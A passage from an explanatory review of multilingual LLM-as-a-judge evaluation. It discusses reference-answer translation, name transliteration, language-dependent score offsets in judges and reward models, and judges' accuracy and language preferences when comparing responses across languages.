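The other two columns show that language can't be the whole explanation. GLM-4-Flash did far worse with a reference even when everything was in English, while Qwen2.5 72B usually did a little better with one. The experiment also didn't test Telugu references with Telugu responses, so it can't show whether translating the references would have helped. The judges had to reply with only a single number, which may have made it harder for them to work through the comparison.

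These results are compatible with Hercule's, because Hercule was trained on thousands of examples that included references. But an English reference may not help a general-purpose model, and an evaluator can test whether it does on a human-graded sample, as with the rubric language.

### Translating the reference

The experiment in the last row of the Hercule table isolates the language of the reference. Doddapaneni and colleagues translated the references into French and retrained the judge with them. Agreement was 0.73, compared with 0.75 for English references, a difference they describe as not significant. They recommend English references because these are easier to get and cheaper to process.

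French is the easiest of the six languages for this test, except perhaps German. It shares an alphabet and a lot of vocabulary with English, and the base model had probably seen plenty of it. The team did not try the other languages because of the translation cost and because text in scripts such as Telugu takes up more of the judge's limited input. So we don't know whether a Telugu reference would be better or worse than an English one for a Telugu response. The comparison of Spanish and Basque judges by Zubiaga and colleagues can't answer this either, because they also translated the rubric.

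Translation can also introduce errors into the reference. A mistranslated reference makes the judge mark down correct responses from every system, so all of them look weaker in that language than they are.

Such errors can be common even in professional translations. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, checked samples from three sets of questions in six languages. In MMMLU, a professionally translated multiple-choice exam, they found major defects in 38 of 144 sampled items. In 23 of these, the answer options no longer matched the originals. The team had translated the other two sets mostly with Claude Opus 4.7 and then checked the translations themselves, and they found one major defect in each.

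Some projects use another model to check translated references. *XHotpotQA* (2026) has a judge compare each short translated answer with the English one, giving 70% of the weight to whether the two state the same fact, 20% to names, numbers and terms, and 10% to fluency. The judge accepts small differences in how a name is spelled in another script. This check can catch a wrong date, but the approved reference still contains only one spelling of a name, and a correct response may use another.

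An evaluator can also show the judge reference answers in two languages. For their free-text factual questions, Yeom and colleagues gave the judge, M-Prometheus 14B, a reference in the language requested for the response, an English reference as a cross-check, and any alternative English names for the answer. On questions about the history, geography and culture of particular language communities, the judge accepted the same share of English and Korean responses as human reviewers did. Its acceptance rate was 11 percentage points lower than theirs for Chinese responses and 14 points lower for Hindi.

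There were only about 50 responses per language, so the Hindi gap amounts to about seven responses. The team also counted malformed judge outputs and scores of 3 as "incorrect", and Hindi had the most of these combined. Still, having both references didn't guarantee equal treatment. The experiment didn't test either reference alone, so it can't show how much the second one helped.

### When the name is in another script

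Suppose a Russian user asks who narrates most of the Sherlock Holmes stories. The English reference is "Watson", and the chatbot correctly answers "Ватсон". Russian translators have used two spellings of the name, "Ватсон" and "Уотсон", and readers know both. A simple program that looks for the reference in the response would give these results:

| Set-up | Reference | Response | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
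| English reference, untranslated response | Watson | Ватсон | No |
| Reference translated into Russian | Уотсон | Ватсон | No |
| Response converted to Latin letters one by one | Watson | Vatson | No |
| Response translated by someone who knows the character | Watson | Watson | Yes |

The response is correct in all four comparisons but fails three of them. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) lists real failures of this kind from Russian question answering. In some, the response gave a name in English while the reference gave it in Russian. In others, the two used different Cyrillic spellings.

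A model judge should do better than string matching because it can recognise that two names belong to the same person, but how well it does this also depends on the script. Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, tested models on 601 pairs of names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, with each name written in Latin letters or in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. With the question in English, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 56% of the matching pairs when both names were in Latin letters and 28% when both were in Devanagari. When the two names were in different scripts, it recognised 61% to 66%.

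So for this model, translating an English reference into Devanagari to match the response could make grading worse. Mistral-Small 24B showed a similar pattern. The test was harder than recognising two spellings of "Watson", and it used fairly small models that were not grading responses, so the percentages wouldn't apply to a current judge. Qwen was also too strict overall. It rejected nearly all the non-matching pairs, whereas Gemma 2 2B accepted almost all the matching pairs but also many non-matching ones.

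Converting names automatically doesn't solve the problem. Gopal and colleagues tried five conversion schemes, which produced the usual Latin spelling for at most 4.5% of names and did not reliably improve Qwen's answers. Using the usual Latin spelling did improve them reliably. An evaluator can therefore add to each reference the accepted spellings from a source such as Wikidata, where the team found its names.

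Evaluators can also explain in the prompt what counts as a match. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) uses English references and has the judge accept a translation or transliteration of the correct answer. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) also allows honorifics and common synonyms. The prompt also needs a rule for correct answers in an unexpected language. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in Indian languages, accepts different names for the same king but marks a response wrong if its language differs from the question's. Yeom and colleagues told their judge not to penalise a difference in language. Because the same response could pass one test and fail the other, evaluators should state their rule when they publish results.

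Judges have much less trouble with multiple-choice questions because they mainly have to match an option. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), Gemma 3 12B graded answers to a multilingual exam with 97.3% accuracy in Arabic and 97.4% in English.

### Translating the response into English

Translating the response first lets the judge work entirely in English, but the score then depends partly on the translation. A Spanish response that begins "El luna" has the wrong article, but the mistake disappears when it is translated as "The moon". Translation can also introduce errors. The Spanish "un billón" means a million million, so a translator who writes "a billion" makes a correct figure a thousand times too small.

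Mehrabi and colleagues tested translating first as one of their prompting strategies, and it had the lowest mean correlation with human scores, 0.321. The English prompt that named the response language averaged 0.422, and the English specialist-role prompt averaged 0.483. These means cover three datasets, two of which contain only English text and so needed no translation. On the African-language dataset, the four judges' correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.33 when translating first and from 0.33 to 0.41 with the prompt that named the language.

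The test was unusually hard for this approach. The responses had been translated from English and were graded partly on fluency, so translating them back removed some of what the judge was supposed to grade. The judge also had to translate the text "mentally" and state its understanding in English. The result is good evidence against using this method to grade writing quality in lower-resource languages, but it doesn't show how well a separate translation system would work for checking facts.

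*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared scores for the same responses in their original language and in English translation, using the same five-point rubric. The scores were similar for most of the high- and mid-resource languages. For Zulu, the lowest-resource language tested, the scores for the English translations were more extreme and indicated more support for limiting rights. The comparison included no human grades, so it doesn't show which Zulu scores were more accurate.

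Researchers often do little to check the translation. *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025) machine-translated responses into English before grading and asked two other language models whether a random sample had kept its meaning. Those models may make the same errors as the translator, especially in languages that all of them handle poorly, so a fluent reader is a better check.

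Translating responses is easiest to defend when the evaluator cares only about content, machines translate the language well, and the judge is clearly weaker in it than in English. Even then, the evaluator can also give the judge the original text. *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025) uses machine translation in other steps but gives the judge the untranslated question and response for the final verdict to avoid translation bias. If the rubric mentions grammar, tone or style, the judge needs to read the original.

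## How the response's language shifts absolute scores

Pointwise scores also change with the language of the response. An evaluator can choose the language of the rubric and the reference answer, but the response has to be in the language the user needs. In one test with parallel items, four judges gave the same responses an average of 3.20 in Italian and 3.71 in Hindi on a five-point scale. Researchers disagree about whether responses in lower-resource languages usually score higher or lower, and the direction seems to depend partly on whether the responses are good or bad.

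### The same responses in 23 languages

For this test, Zhou and colleagues used RewardBench, an English test set that pairs each question with a better and a worse response, and a version of it in 22 other languages. The items cover ordinary chat, chat questions designed to mislead a judge ("Chat-Hard"), safety, and reasoning (maths and code). The team graded only the worse response in each pair, which leaves room for scores to rise.

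Eight evaluators each scored 100 responses per category in every language, about 9,200 in all. Four were judges prompted to give an "absolute quality score from 1 to 5" without being told what any of the scores meant. The other four were reward models. Their scores have no fixed range, so the team rescaled them to an average of zero.

| Language | Aya 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B | M-Prometheus 14B | Average of judges | Average of reward models (rescaled) |
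|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.32 | 3.57 | 3.77 | 3.18 | 3.71 | +0.22 |
| Greek | 4.08 | 3.25 | 3.63 | 3.10 | 3.51 | +0.54 |
| Hebrew | 4.00 | 3.24 | 3.84 | 2.71 | 3.44 | +0.29 |
| Arabic | 4.05 | 3.33 | 3.60 | 2.57 | 3.39 | +0.22 |
| Chinese | 4.07 | 3.14 | 3.46 | 2.67 | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.84 | 2.97 | 3.28 | 2.92 | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.90 | 3.07 | 3.33 | 2.63 | 3.23 | −0.30 |
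| Italian | 4.00 | 3.05 | 3.25 | 2.50 | 3.20 | −0.07 |

The differences between languages were statistically significant for all eight evaluators. The judges' average for Hindi stands out, and their averages for the other 22 languages lie within 0.31 of each other. The reward models gave their highest average to Greek, followed by Hebrew, and their lowest to English.

Individual judges differ considerably from these averages. M-Prometheus, the only judge trained to grade in many languages, gave English its fourth-highest score of the 23 languages. It scored Arabic 0.35 lower than English, while the other three judges scored Arabic 0.2 to 0.4 higher than English. *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators*, an earlier poster by Zhou, Resck and colleagues on the same experiment, reports how closely each pair of judges' language averages correlate. The mean correlation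 is 0.53 on Chat-Hard but only about 0.31 over all categories, where individual pairs range from −0.04 to 0.77. An offset measured with one judge is therefore a poor guide to another judge's offset.

Zhou and colleagues then compared the scores with each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages that developers use to train language models. For the reward models, the rank correlation was −0.81, so languages with less text online tended to get higher scores. The association was weaker for the judges, but the paper gives no coefficient for it.

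"Lower-resource" is a relative term here. A standard classification puts all 23 languages in its high or middle groups, including Hindi in the high group, so the experiment provides no evidence about Swahili or Yoruba. Script may also matter, since Greek, Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi use non-Latin scripts. But script can't be the whole explanation, because the reward models scored Chinese as low as Indonesian, which uses the Latin alphabet.

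The size of the shift also depended on the task. The gap between the reward models' highest- and lowest-scoring languages was 1.62 on Chat-Hard, 1.46 on safety, 0.97 on chat and 0.46 on reasoning. The gap on reasoning was probably small because computer code looks much the same after translation.

### What a shift does at a cutoff

Suppose a filter accepts responses that score at least 3.5. Scores in two languages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8, but the mean is 3.2 in one and 3.65 in the other. The cutoff is 0.38 standard deviations above the first mean and 0.19 below the second, so 35% of responses pass in the first language and 57% in the second. If the responses are equally good, the whole 22-percentage-point difference comes from the offset between the two languages' scores.

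With a stricter cutoff of 4.5, the figures are 5% and 14%. The difference is now only 9 points, but a response in the favoured language is almost three times as likely to pass.

Zhou and colleagues measured such gaps directly. For each evaluator and category, they set a cutoff that about half of a held-out set of responses would pass, then applied it to the remaining responses in every language. The table shows the difference in acceptance rate between the most and least favoured languages, averaged over the four reward models.

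| Category | Gap in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 |
| Chat-Hard | 43.0 |
| Safety | 36.9 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 |

Individual models can have larger gaps than these averages. On safety items, the reward model Skywork-Llama 8B accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. In one item, the prompt is "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" The worse response treats the premise as true instead of challenging it. It scored −4.51 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed.

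Developers usually validate evaluators by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. An offset shared by both responses cancels out, so this check can't detect it. The paper's abstract contrasts the 43-point gap with pairwise accuracy above 90%, but the gap comes from Chat-Hard, and the paper reports accuracy only for chat and safety. The evaluators averaged between 80% and 91% in those two categories.

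Better evidence for the same point comes from the results with pairwise accuracy above 95%, where acceptance rates still differed by up to 34 points. Accuracy was also less stable across languages than the paper suggests. One reward model, URM-Llama 8B, chose the better chat response 97% of the time in English and 56% in Hebrew, so an ordinary pairwise test would have exposed a problem in that case.

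### Results for newer judges

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, on two of the categories.

| Judge and category | Highest minus lowest language average | Rank correlation with resource level | Gap in acceptance rate (points) | Highest-scoring languages | Lowest-scoring languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, safety | 0.63 | −0.58 | 19.6 | Hindi, Hebrew, Greek | English, Korean, Japanese |
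| GPT-4.1-mini, Chat-Hard | 0.55 | −0.71 | 14.0 | Hindi, Vietnamese, Hebrew | English, French, Japanese |
| Qwen3-32B, safety | 1.28 | −0.68 | 32.7 | Hindi, Persian, Hebrew | English, French, Italian |
| Qwen3-32B, Chat-Hard | 0.71 | −0.73 | 29.7 | Hebrew, Hindi, Greek | French, English, Italian |

For comparison, the four original judges had ranges between 0.46 and 0.97 on safety and between 0.58 and 1.14 on Chat-Hard. GPT-4.1-mini's ranges are near the low end of these, but Qwen3-32B has the widest range of any judge on safety. Qwen3-32B reasons at length before it answers, which evidently didn't remove the effect.

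Both judges are small models from 2025, though the paper calls them "frontier". The best current models are far more capable, so these results don't show how much of the shift remains in them. The coding-agent experiment included stronger judges, but it changed only the language of the grading prompt and the requirements, not the language of the response.

### What else changed with the response

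The judges in the 23-language test read a translated rubric, so some or all of the half-point shift in their scores could come from the rubric instead of the response. Zhou and colleagues didn't run a test that kept the rubric in English, which would separate the two effects.

The reward models provide cleaner evidence. With no rubric to read, their shift must come from the question and the response.

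Translation quality is another complication. Zhou and colleagues describe the set's 22 translations as professional human translations. But Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), who built the set and describe it in *M-REWARDBENCH*, used Google Translate, then had people check the results and remove items with several errors or with concepts specific to English. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish also compared a sample of the response pairs and, after corrections, agreed with the original choice of the better response in 94% to 98% of cases.

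That check shows that the better response usually stayed better, but not that the worse response stayed just as bad, which matters when the judge scores only the worse one. A clumsy translation would normally lower quality, which makes the higher scores more surprising. But translation can also weaken the flaw that made a response bad. For example, dangerous instructions might become too vague to follow, so a higher score would be partly correct.

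### Does uncertainty raise the score?

Responses in languages with less training text get higher scores, even though language models generally perform worse in those languages. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model's representation of good text is less precise in these languages, which makes its scoring more lenient. They tested this explanation on the reward models in several steps.

To measure uncertainty, they first calculated each response's summed negative log-likelihood (NLL) with the language model underlying each reward model. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text before it. The negative logarithm of that probability is larger for less likely tokens, at about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The NLL is the sum of these values over the whole response, so a high total means that the model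 gave the response a low probability.

In averages over all models and categories, languages with a higher total NLL also had higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The correlation is much weaker for individual combinations of model and category, with a mean of 0.38, and it is significantly positive in only 9 of the 16. For the Gemma-based reward model on reasoning, it is significantly negative, at −0.66.

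The team then fitted three regressions that predict a response's score from its NLL alone, its language alone, or both. If uncertainty explained the whole effect of language, adding language to the NLL model should make no difference. The table shows how much of the variation in scores each regression explained for four of the 16 combinations.

| Reward model and category | NLL alone | Language alone | Both |
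|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen 7B, reasoning | 21.9% | 0.7% | 24.6% |
| BTRM-Qwen 7B, safety | 1.7% | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B, Chat-Hard | 1.4% | 16.5% | 20.5% |
| URM-Llama 8B, safety | 11.5% | 2.4% | 12.4% |

Adding language significantly improved the prediction in 15 of the 16 combinations, all except URM-Llama on safety. So two responses with the same NLL tend to get different scores if they are in different languages.

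Finally, the team tested the pattern within each language. If improbable text gets higher scores, then harder-to-predict Hindi responses, for example, should score above more predictable ones. The team fitted a separate line for each language and checked whether it sloped up or down. Each cell below gives the number of languages, out of 23, with a significant upward slope, followed by the number with a significant downward slope.

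| Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen 7B | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 23 / 0 |
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 1 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 0 / 7 | 0 / 16 | 16 / 0 | 19 / 0 |
| URM-Llama 8B | 0 / 16 | 0 / 23 | 23 / 0 | 8 / 0 |

On the same Chat-Hard responses, one reward model tended to score improbable text higher in all 23 languages, while another tended to score it lower in all 23. The difficulty of the content therefore can't fully explain why scores shift between languages.

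The measure itself is also a problem, because language models split less familiar languages into more tokens, and every token adds to the sum. With URM-Llama's underlying model, the average total is 9,441 for Hebrew and 3,603 for English, but the average per token is almost the same, at 34.0 and 33.5. Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from the number of tokens. The paper argues that dividing by the number of tokens cancels out real uncertainty. But a reward model that simply gives higher scores to longer token sequences would produce the same correlation.

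The per-token values are also implausibly high. A model guessing at random among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary would average about 12, or 17 with base-2 logarithms. An average near 34 suggests an error in the calculation.

Other measures of uncertainty don't use token probabilities. URM-Llama scores five aspects of a response separately, and its scores were higher in languages where those five scores differed more (a correlation of 0.73). For two of the judges, the team sampled five written judgments of each response and measured how much they differed in meaning. This difference correlated with each language's average score at 0.68 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.65 for Llama 3.1 70B. These results support a link between scores and uncertainty, but with only 23 languages, anything that varies with the amount of training text would show a similar correlation.

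### Do lower-resource languages gain or lose?

*Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2023) had already reported generous scoring. It compared GPT-4's scores with those of three native speakers per text, on more than 7,300 texts in English and eight other languages. The grading prompt was in English. On measures scored from 0 to 2, GPT-4 gave a 2 in most cases, even when the native speakers disagreed with each other or gave lower scores. In Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese, the native speakers disagreed on 26% of the texts, and GPT-4 almost never gave those texts a 0 or 1.

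This is generosity compared with human graders, whereas Zhou and colleagues compared languages with each other. The texts weren't parallel, and GPT-4 had written them itself. Most were good, so a judge that gave every text a 2 would have agreed with people most of the time. Even the least-resourced languages in the study, Czech, Italian and Portuguese, have plenty of text online.

A check by Hada and colleagues suggests how the generosity might arise. They shuffled 10% of the words in each text and asked GPT-4 again whether it sounded right to a native speaker. For documents written from a short prompt, the scores never fell in Chinese or Japanese. The researchers note that word order may be more flexible in those languages, but GPT-4 may also have failed to notice the shuffled words.

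*MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) found a different pattern when it tested judges and reward models on parallel items in 122 languages, with 50 items per language. Each item asks for an example of a reading comprehension test. The good response is a real test, translated by people, and the bad one combines a passage, a question and answer options from different tests. In languages with less training text, the good responses scored lower and the bad ones scored higher.

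Son and colleagues measure this by taking the gap between the average scores of good and bad responses in each language, dividing it by the largest gap in any language, and averaging the results. If the gap is 4 points in English, 3 in Hindi and 1 in Amharic, the index is (1 + 0.75 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.67. An index of 1 would mean equal gaps in every language. Proprietary judges scored about 0.8 or more, while open judges and reward models rarely scored above 0.6. The index does not detect a uniform shift in scores, because adding a point to every Hindi score would leave the gap unchanged.

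Prometheus 2, an open judge, gave a good response a 5 in English, describing its question as clear and focused, but gave the Malayalam version a 1 because the question was supposedly "disconnected from the passage". It also gave a test response that did not match its passage a 1 in English but a 5 in Amharic, where its written reasoning stated that the passage supported the question. The judge apparently failed to interpret the Malayalam and Amharic texts and produced unfounded reasons for its scores.

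Some studies also report lower scores. In *Do LLMs exhibit the same commonsense capabilities across languages?* (2025), two judges rated the English output of Llama and Qwen models above their output in other languages. But the models wrote separate texts in each language, so the English texts may have been better. The correct answers in Fu and Liu's test should all have earned a 5, the top score, so the test couldn't show whether judges score too generously. The average ranged from 3.07 to 4.86, depending on the judge and task.

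Changing the grading prompt can reverse which languages score higher, even when the graded texts stay the same. Mehrabi and colleagues also compared average scores in English and in low-resource languages. Maths solutions scored 0.79 higher in the low-resource languages when an English prompt named the response language, but 0.54 higher in English when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The exact figures are unreliable because there were only eight problems per language. The direction of the gap also varied by task, though the differences were smaller. With the plain English prompt, English responses scored 0.25 higher on question answering and 0.10 lower on summaries.

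| Study | Responses graded | Parallel? | Result outside English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | The worse response of each pair | Yes | Usually higher, most clearly in lower-resource languages |
| Son and colleagues | One good and one bad response | Yes | Good responses lower and bad ones higher in lower-resource languages |
| Hada and colleagues | GPT-4's own texts, mostly good | No | Higher than native speakers' scores |
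| Fu and Liu | Correct answers only | Yes | Average below the correct grade, English included |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | Mostly human reference texts | Partly | Higher or lower, depending on task and prompt |

The quality of the graded responses explains part of the disagreement. Suppose a judge gives good responses 4.5 and bad ones 2.0 in English, but 3.8 and 2.8 in Amharic. A system with 80% good responses would average 4.0 in English and 3.6 in Amharic, while one with 20% good responses would average 2.5 in English and 3.0 in Amharic. The judge would seem harsh in Amharic to a researcher who tested only the strong system, and generous to one who tested only the weak system. In the earlier model of a score, this is an interaction, so subtracting one offset per language can't fully correct it.

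The higher scores that Zhou and colleagues found for bad responses fit this pattern. Reward scores in their study also varied most in English and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi, as we would expect if the judge separates good and bad responses less clearly in those three languages. But a pull towards the middle can't explain all their results. Aya gave the worse chat responses an average of 4.42 in English, already near the top of the scale, and 4.64 in Hindi, even further from the middle. Some judges therefore seem to shift scores upward in general as well.

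The range of languages may explain more of it. A judge that reads Hindi or Greek fairly well might follow the content but miss some of the flaws, which would raise scores. A judge that barely reads Amharic has to guess, which tends to lower scores for good responses and raise them for bad ones. None of these experiments tests that explanation directly. That would require grading good and bad parallel responses in both kinds of language with the same English rubric.

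*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* warns that judges often overestimate performance in low-resource languages. The parallel tests mostly support that warning for flawed responses. But evidence from 122 languages suggests that judges underrate good responses in the lowest-resource languages, so lowering those scores to correct for generosity would make them less accurate.

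## How language changes the choice between two responses

If an AI judge scores all responses in a language higher or lower by the same amount, that offset cancels out when it compares two responses in that language. When the two responses are in different languages, a preference for either language directly affects the verdict.

A judge may have to compare responses in different languages when a chatbot answers in the wrong one. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) describes a prompt that asks for an explanation in Hungarian of how the economy works. One model gave a detailed English answer with bulleted lists, and the other gave a concise Hungarian answer. The judge, GPT-4o, preferred the English answer. The researchers changed their judge prompt to penalise responses in the wrong language.

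A judge is less likely to pick the worse response when both are in the same language than when the languages differ, but it may still do so if, for example, the responses are in Hindi and it reads Hindi poorly. Two experiments from 2026 cover same-language and mixed-language pairs, and their results seem to conflict on whether judges prefer English.

### The same pairs in English, Chinese and a mixture

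Shaojie Yin's *Does the Judge Prefer English?* presents a test called Judge-LS ("LS" stands for "language switching"). The test uses LLMBar, a set of 419 items from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023). Each item has an instruction, two responses and a label showing which response follows the instruction better. In 319 of the items, the worse response is adversarial, which often means it is plausible but subtly wrong.

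Yin had GPT-4.1 Mini translate every item into Chinese and also rewrite it in a mixture of Chinese and English, the way people often write about technical subjects. Four judges compared the responses in all three versions and in both orders, and they could declare a tie. Each judge made two further comparisons per item, described below, bringing the total to 13,408 judgements. In this table, accuracy counts a tie as wrong.

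| Judge | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Chinese | Accuracy, mixture | Verdicts changed, English to Chinese | Verdicts changed, English to mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 11.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.5% | 83.3% | 82.3% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.5% | 74.0% | 73.9% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 77.9% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% |

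Every judge was most accurate in English, and all eight drops in accuracy in other languages are statistically significant. Changing the language changed 10.7% to 14.4% of verdicts, which is two to four times the drop in accuracy because some verdicts went from wrong to right.

Claude Haiku 4.5 shows how the numbers fit together. With 419 pairs in two orders, it made 838 judgements in each language. It got 658 right in English and 620 in Chinese, a net loss of 38, or 4.5 percentage points. But 14.1% of the judgements, or 118, changed between correct and incorrect. So:

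lost + gained = 118
lost − gained = 38

That gives 78 correct verdicts lost and 40 gained. The same calculation gives 85 lost and 33 gained for GPT-4.1 Mini, 63 lost and 28 gained for Gemini, and 57 lost and 32 gained for DeepSeek.

Yin emphasises that nearly every flip changed whether the verdict was correct. This is almost inevitable with two responses and few ties, because switching from one response to the other makes a right verdict wrong or a wrong one right. The imbalance between correct verdicts lost and gained is more informative, because it shows that the judges did worse in Chinese and weren't just inconsistent.

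Verdicts also flipped on the 100 ordinary items. The judges averaged 92.7% on these in English, with ties counted as half credit, yet 12.9% of their verdicts changed in Chinese, a higher flip rate than in two of the four adversarial groups.

Some of the flips may come from the translations. Yin told GPT-4.1 Mini to preserve every error, but the only check on all the items was a program that checked for missing text, severe shortening and large changes in the numbers. It flagged 19 items, and without them the flip rates were still 9.1% to 13.8%. The program couldn't detect a corrected mistake or a change of tone. For example, if the task is to correct the spelling of an English sentence, a fluent Chinese translation may contain no misspelling to correct, and the program would not flag it. No bilingual person reviewed the full set, so the share of flips due to translation is unknown.

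### What a flip rate should be compared with

The 14% flip rate may not be entirely due to language, because judges also change their verdicts for other reasons. Yin's results include a baseline for comparison, the share of pairs in which the judge's choice changed when the two responses swapped places.

| Judge | Order swapped, English | Order swapped, Chinese | Order swapped, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
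| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.3% | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.3% | 16.0% | 22.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.6% | 15.3% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 15.0% | 16.7% | 19.1% |

Swapping the order of the two responses in English changed 13.6% of Haiku's choices, and translating the pair into Chinese changed 14.2%. Translation therefore changed its choices about as often as reordering, which adds no information. For each of the other three judges, the two rates also differ by less than 2 percentage points.

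The language effect still matters. Translation into Chinese lowered each judge's accuracy by 3 to 6 points, and order effects don't favour one language in these figures because every pair appears in both orders. Mixing languages also made order matter more. Gemini's choice depended on the order in 22% of mixed-language pairs, compared with 10% of English pairs.

Running the same prompt again gives another baseline. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran each comparison ten times with the judges at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness. Haiku 4.5 gave different verdicts in 0.13% of pairs of runs on the full Arena-Hard benchmark and in 2.9% in a small pilot. Stored answers on the provider's servers could have lowered these rates, but variation between identical runs probably explains little of Haiku's 14.2%.

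GPT-4.1 Mini is noisier. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested it at temperature 0 on 29 pairs of closely matched responses, and an average of 7.9% of runs differed from the majority verdict. Part of that figure is an order effect if the test randomised the order of the responses, as the main experiment did. Still, some of this judge's 14.4% could be ordinary variation between runs on close pairs.

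The majority verdict also changed in 5 of 20 cases when Yagubyan replaced the English judge prompt with an English paraphrase. Translation changes wording too, so some flips may come from the new wording rather than the new language. An English paraphrase of each LLMBar item would help separate the two effects, but Judge-LS doesn't include one.

### A response against its own translation

The two extra comparisons in Judge-LS test for a preference between languages. Yin took the better response from each item and paired the English version with its Chinese translation, in both orders, so the right verdict is a tie.

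| Judge | Tie | English preferred | Chinese preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.5% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95.6% | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.6% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.3% | 2.6% | 15.0% |

The judges mostly rated the two equivalent responses as ties. When they picked a winner, it was more often the Chinese response. Haiku chose Chinese 126 times and English 22 times, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that DeepSeek (15 against 6) and Gemini (36 against 26) favour Chinese is much weaker.

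Haiku may favour Chinese, or GPT-4.1 Mini's translations may have read a little better than the originals. The language of the instruction could also matter, but the paper doesn't specify it for these comparisons. Whatever the cause, a judge can become less accurate in Chinese without preferring English.

### Exam answers in 15 languages

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, covered many more languages. (This is a different team from the one behind the 23-language scoring test.) They used MMMLU, a professionally translated multiple-choice exam, in English and 14 other languages, and paired each question's correct option with an incorrect one. Removing questions whose options were just formulas or numbers left 11,478 questions in each language.

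The seven judges were GPT-5.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Aya Expanse 32B, two Qwen3 models, and two models trained specifically for judging, Prometheus 2 and M-Prometheus. The team prompted them to disregard the language of the answers and reply with only "1" or "2", so they couldn't declare a tie or explain their choice. The team ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results, except that it ran GPT-5.1 on the mixed-language pairs in only one order because of the cost.

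When the question and both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. Llama and the smaller Qwen3 model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing in Swahili and Yoruba. The amount of training text doesn't fully explain this order. The judges did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, even though the researchers class Chinese and Japanese as higher-resource languages. They suggest that similarity to English may help.

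The gap between English and other languages was smallest in subjects such as maths and engineering. It was largest in psychology, business and economics, where questions depend more on wording and local context.

These results don't measure grading ability alone, because the judge has no reference answer and must know the answer to the exam question. A wrong verdict in Yoruba could reflect missing knowledge, poor reading of Yoruba or a bad translation, which is a real possibility given the defects that Yeom and colleagues found in MMMLU. The error rate could well be different for a judge grading travel advice in Yoruba.

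### The language of the question and the language of the answers

Zhou, Luo and colleagues also translated one part at a time. They define two quantities, both measured from the judge's accuracy when everything is in English:

- The question effect is the accuracy lost when only the question is translated.
- The answer effect is the accuracy lost when only the two answers are translated.

Suppose a judge is right 85% of the time when the question and answers are both in English, 82% with a Hindi question and English answers, and 76% with an English question and Hindi answers. Switching only the question to Hindi lowers accuracy by 3 points, while switching only the answers lowers it by 9.

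For most judges and languages, the language of the answers had a larger effect than the language of the question. The exceptions were Llama and the smaller Qwen3 model in Swahili and Yoruba, where accuracy was near 50%, so there was little to compare. The answers probably matter more because the judge has to notice how they differ, while it can often guess the topic of the question from them.

However, the subscripts for the two effects in the preprint's first two equations are the opposite of what the text describes. This is probably a typing error, but if the team calculated the effects from the equations as printed, the labels on the results are swapped and the question had the larger effect. Anyone who relies on this finding should check it against the underlying accuracies.

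### English against another language

In the mixed pairs, one answer was in English and the other in the target language. The team varied which answer was correct and which language the question was in. They measured the preference for English as the judge's accuracy when the correct answer was in English minus its accuracy when the correct answer was in the target language.

For example, a judge might be right 90% of the time when the English answer is correct and 70% of the time when the Swahili answer is correct, which is a 20-point preference for English. Since it can't declare a tie, it picks English in 90% of the cases where English is correct and 30% of the cases where Swahili is. If the two cases are equally common, it picks English 60% of the time overall, when it should do so half the time.

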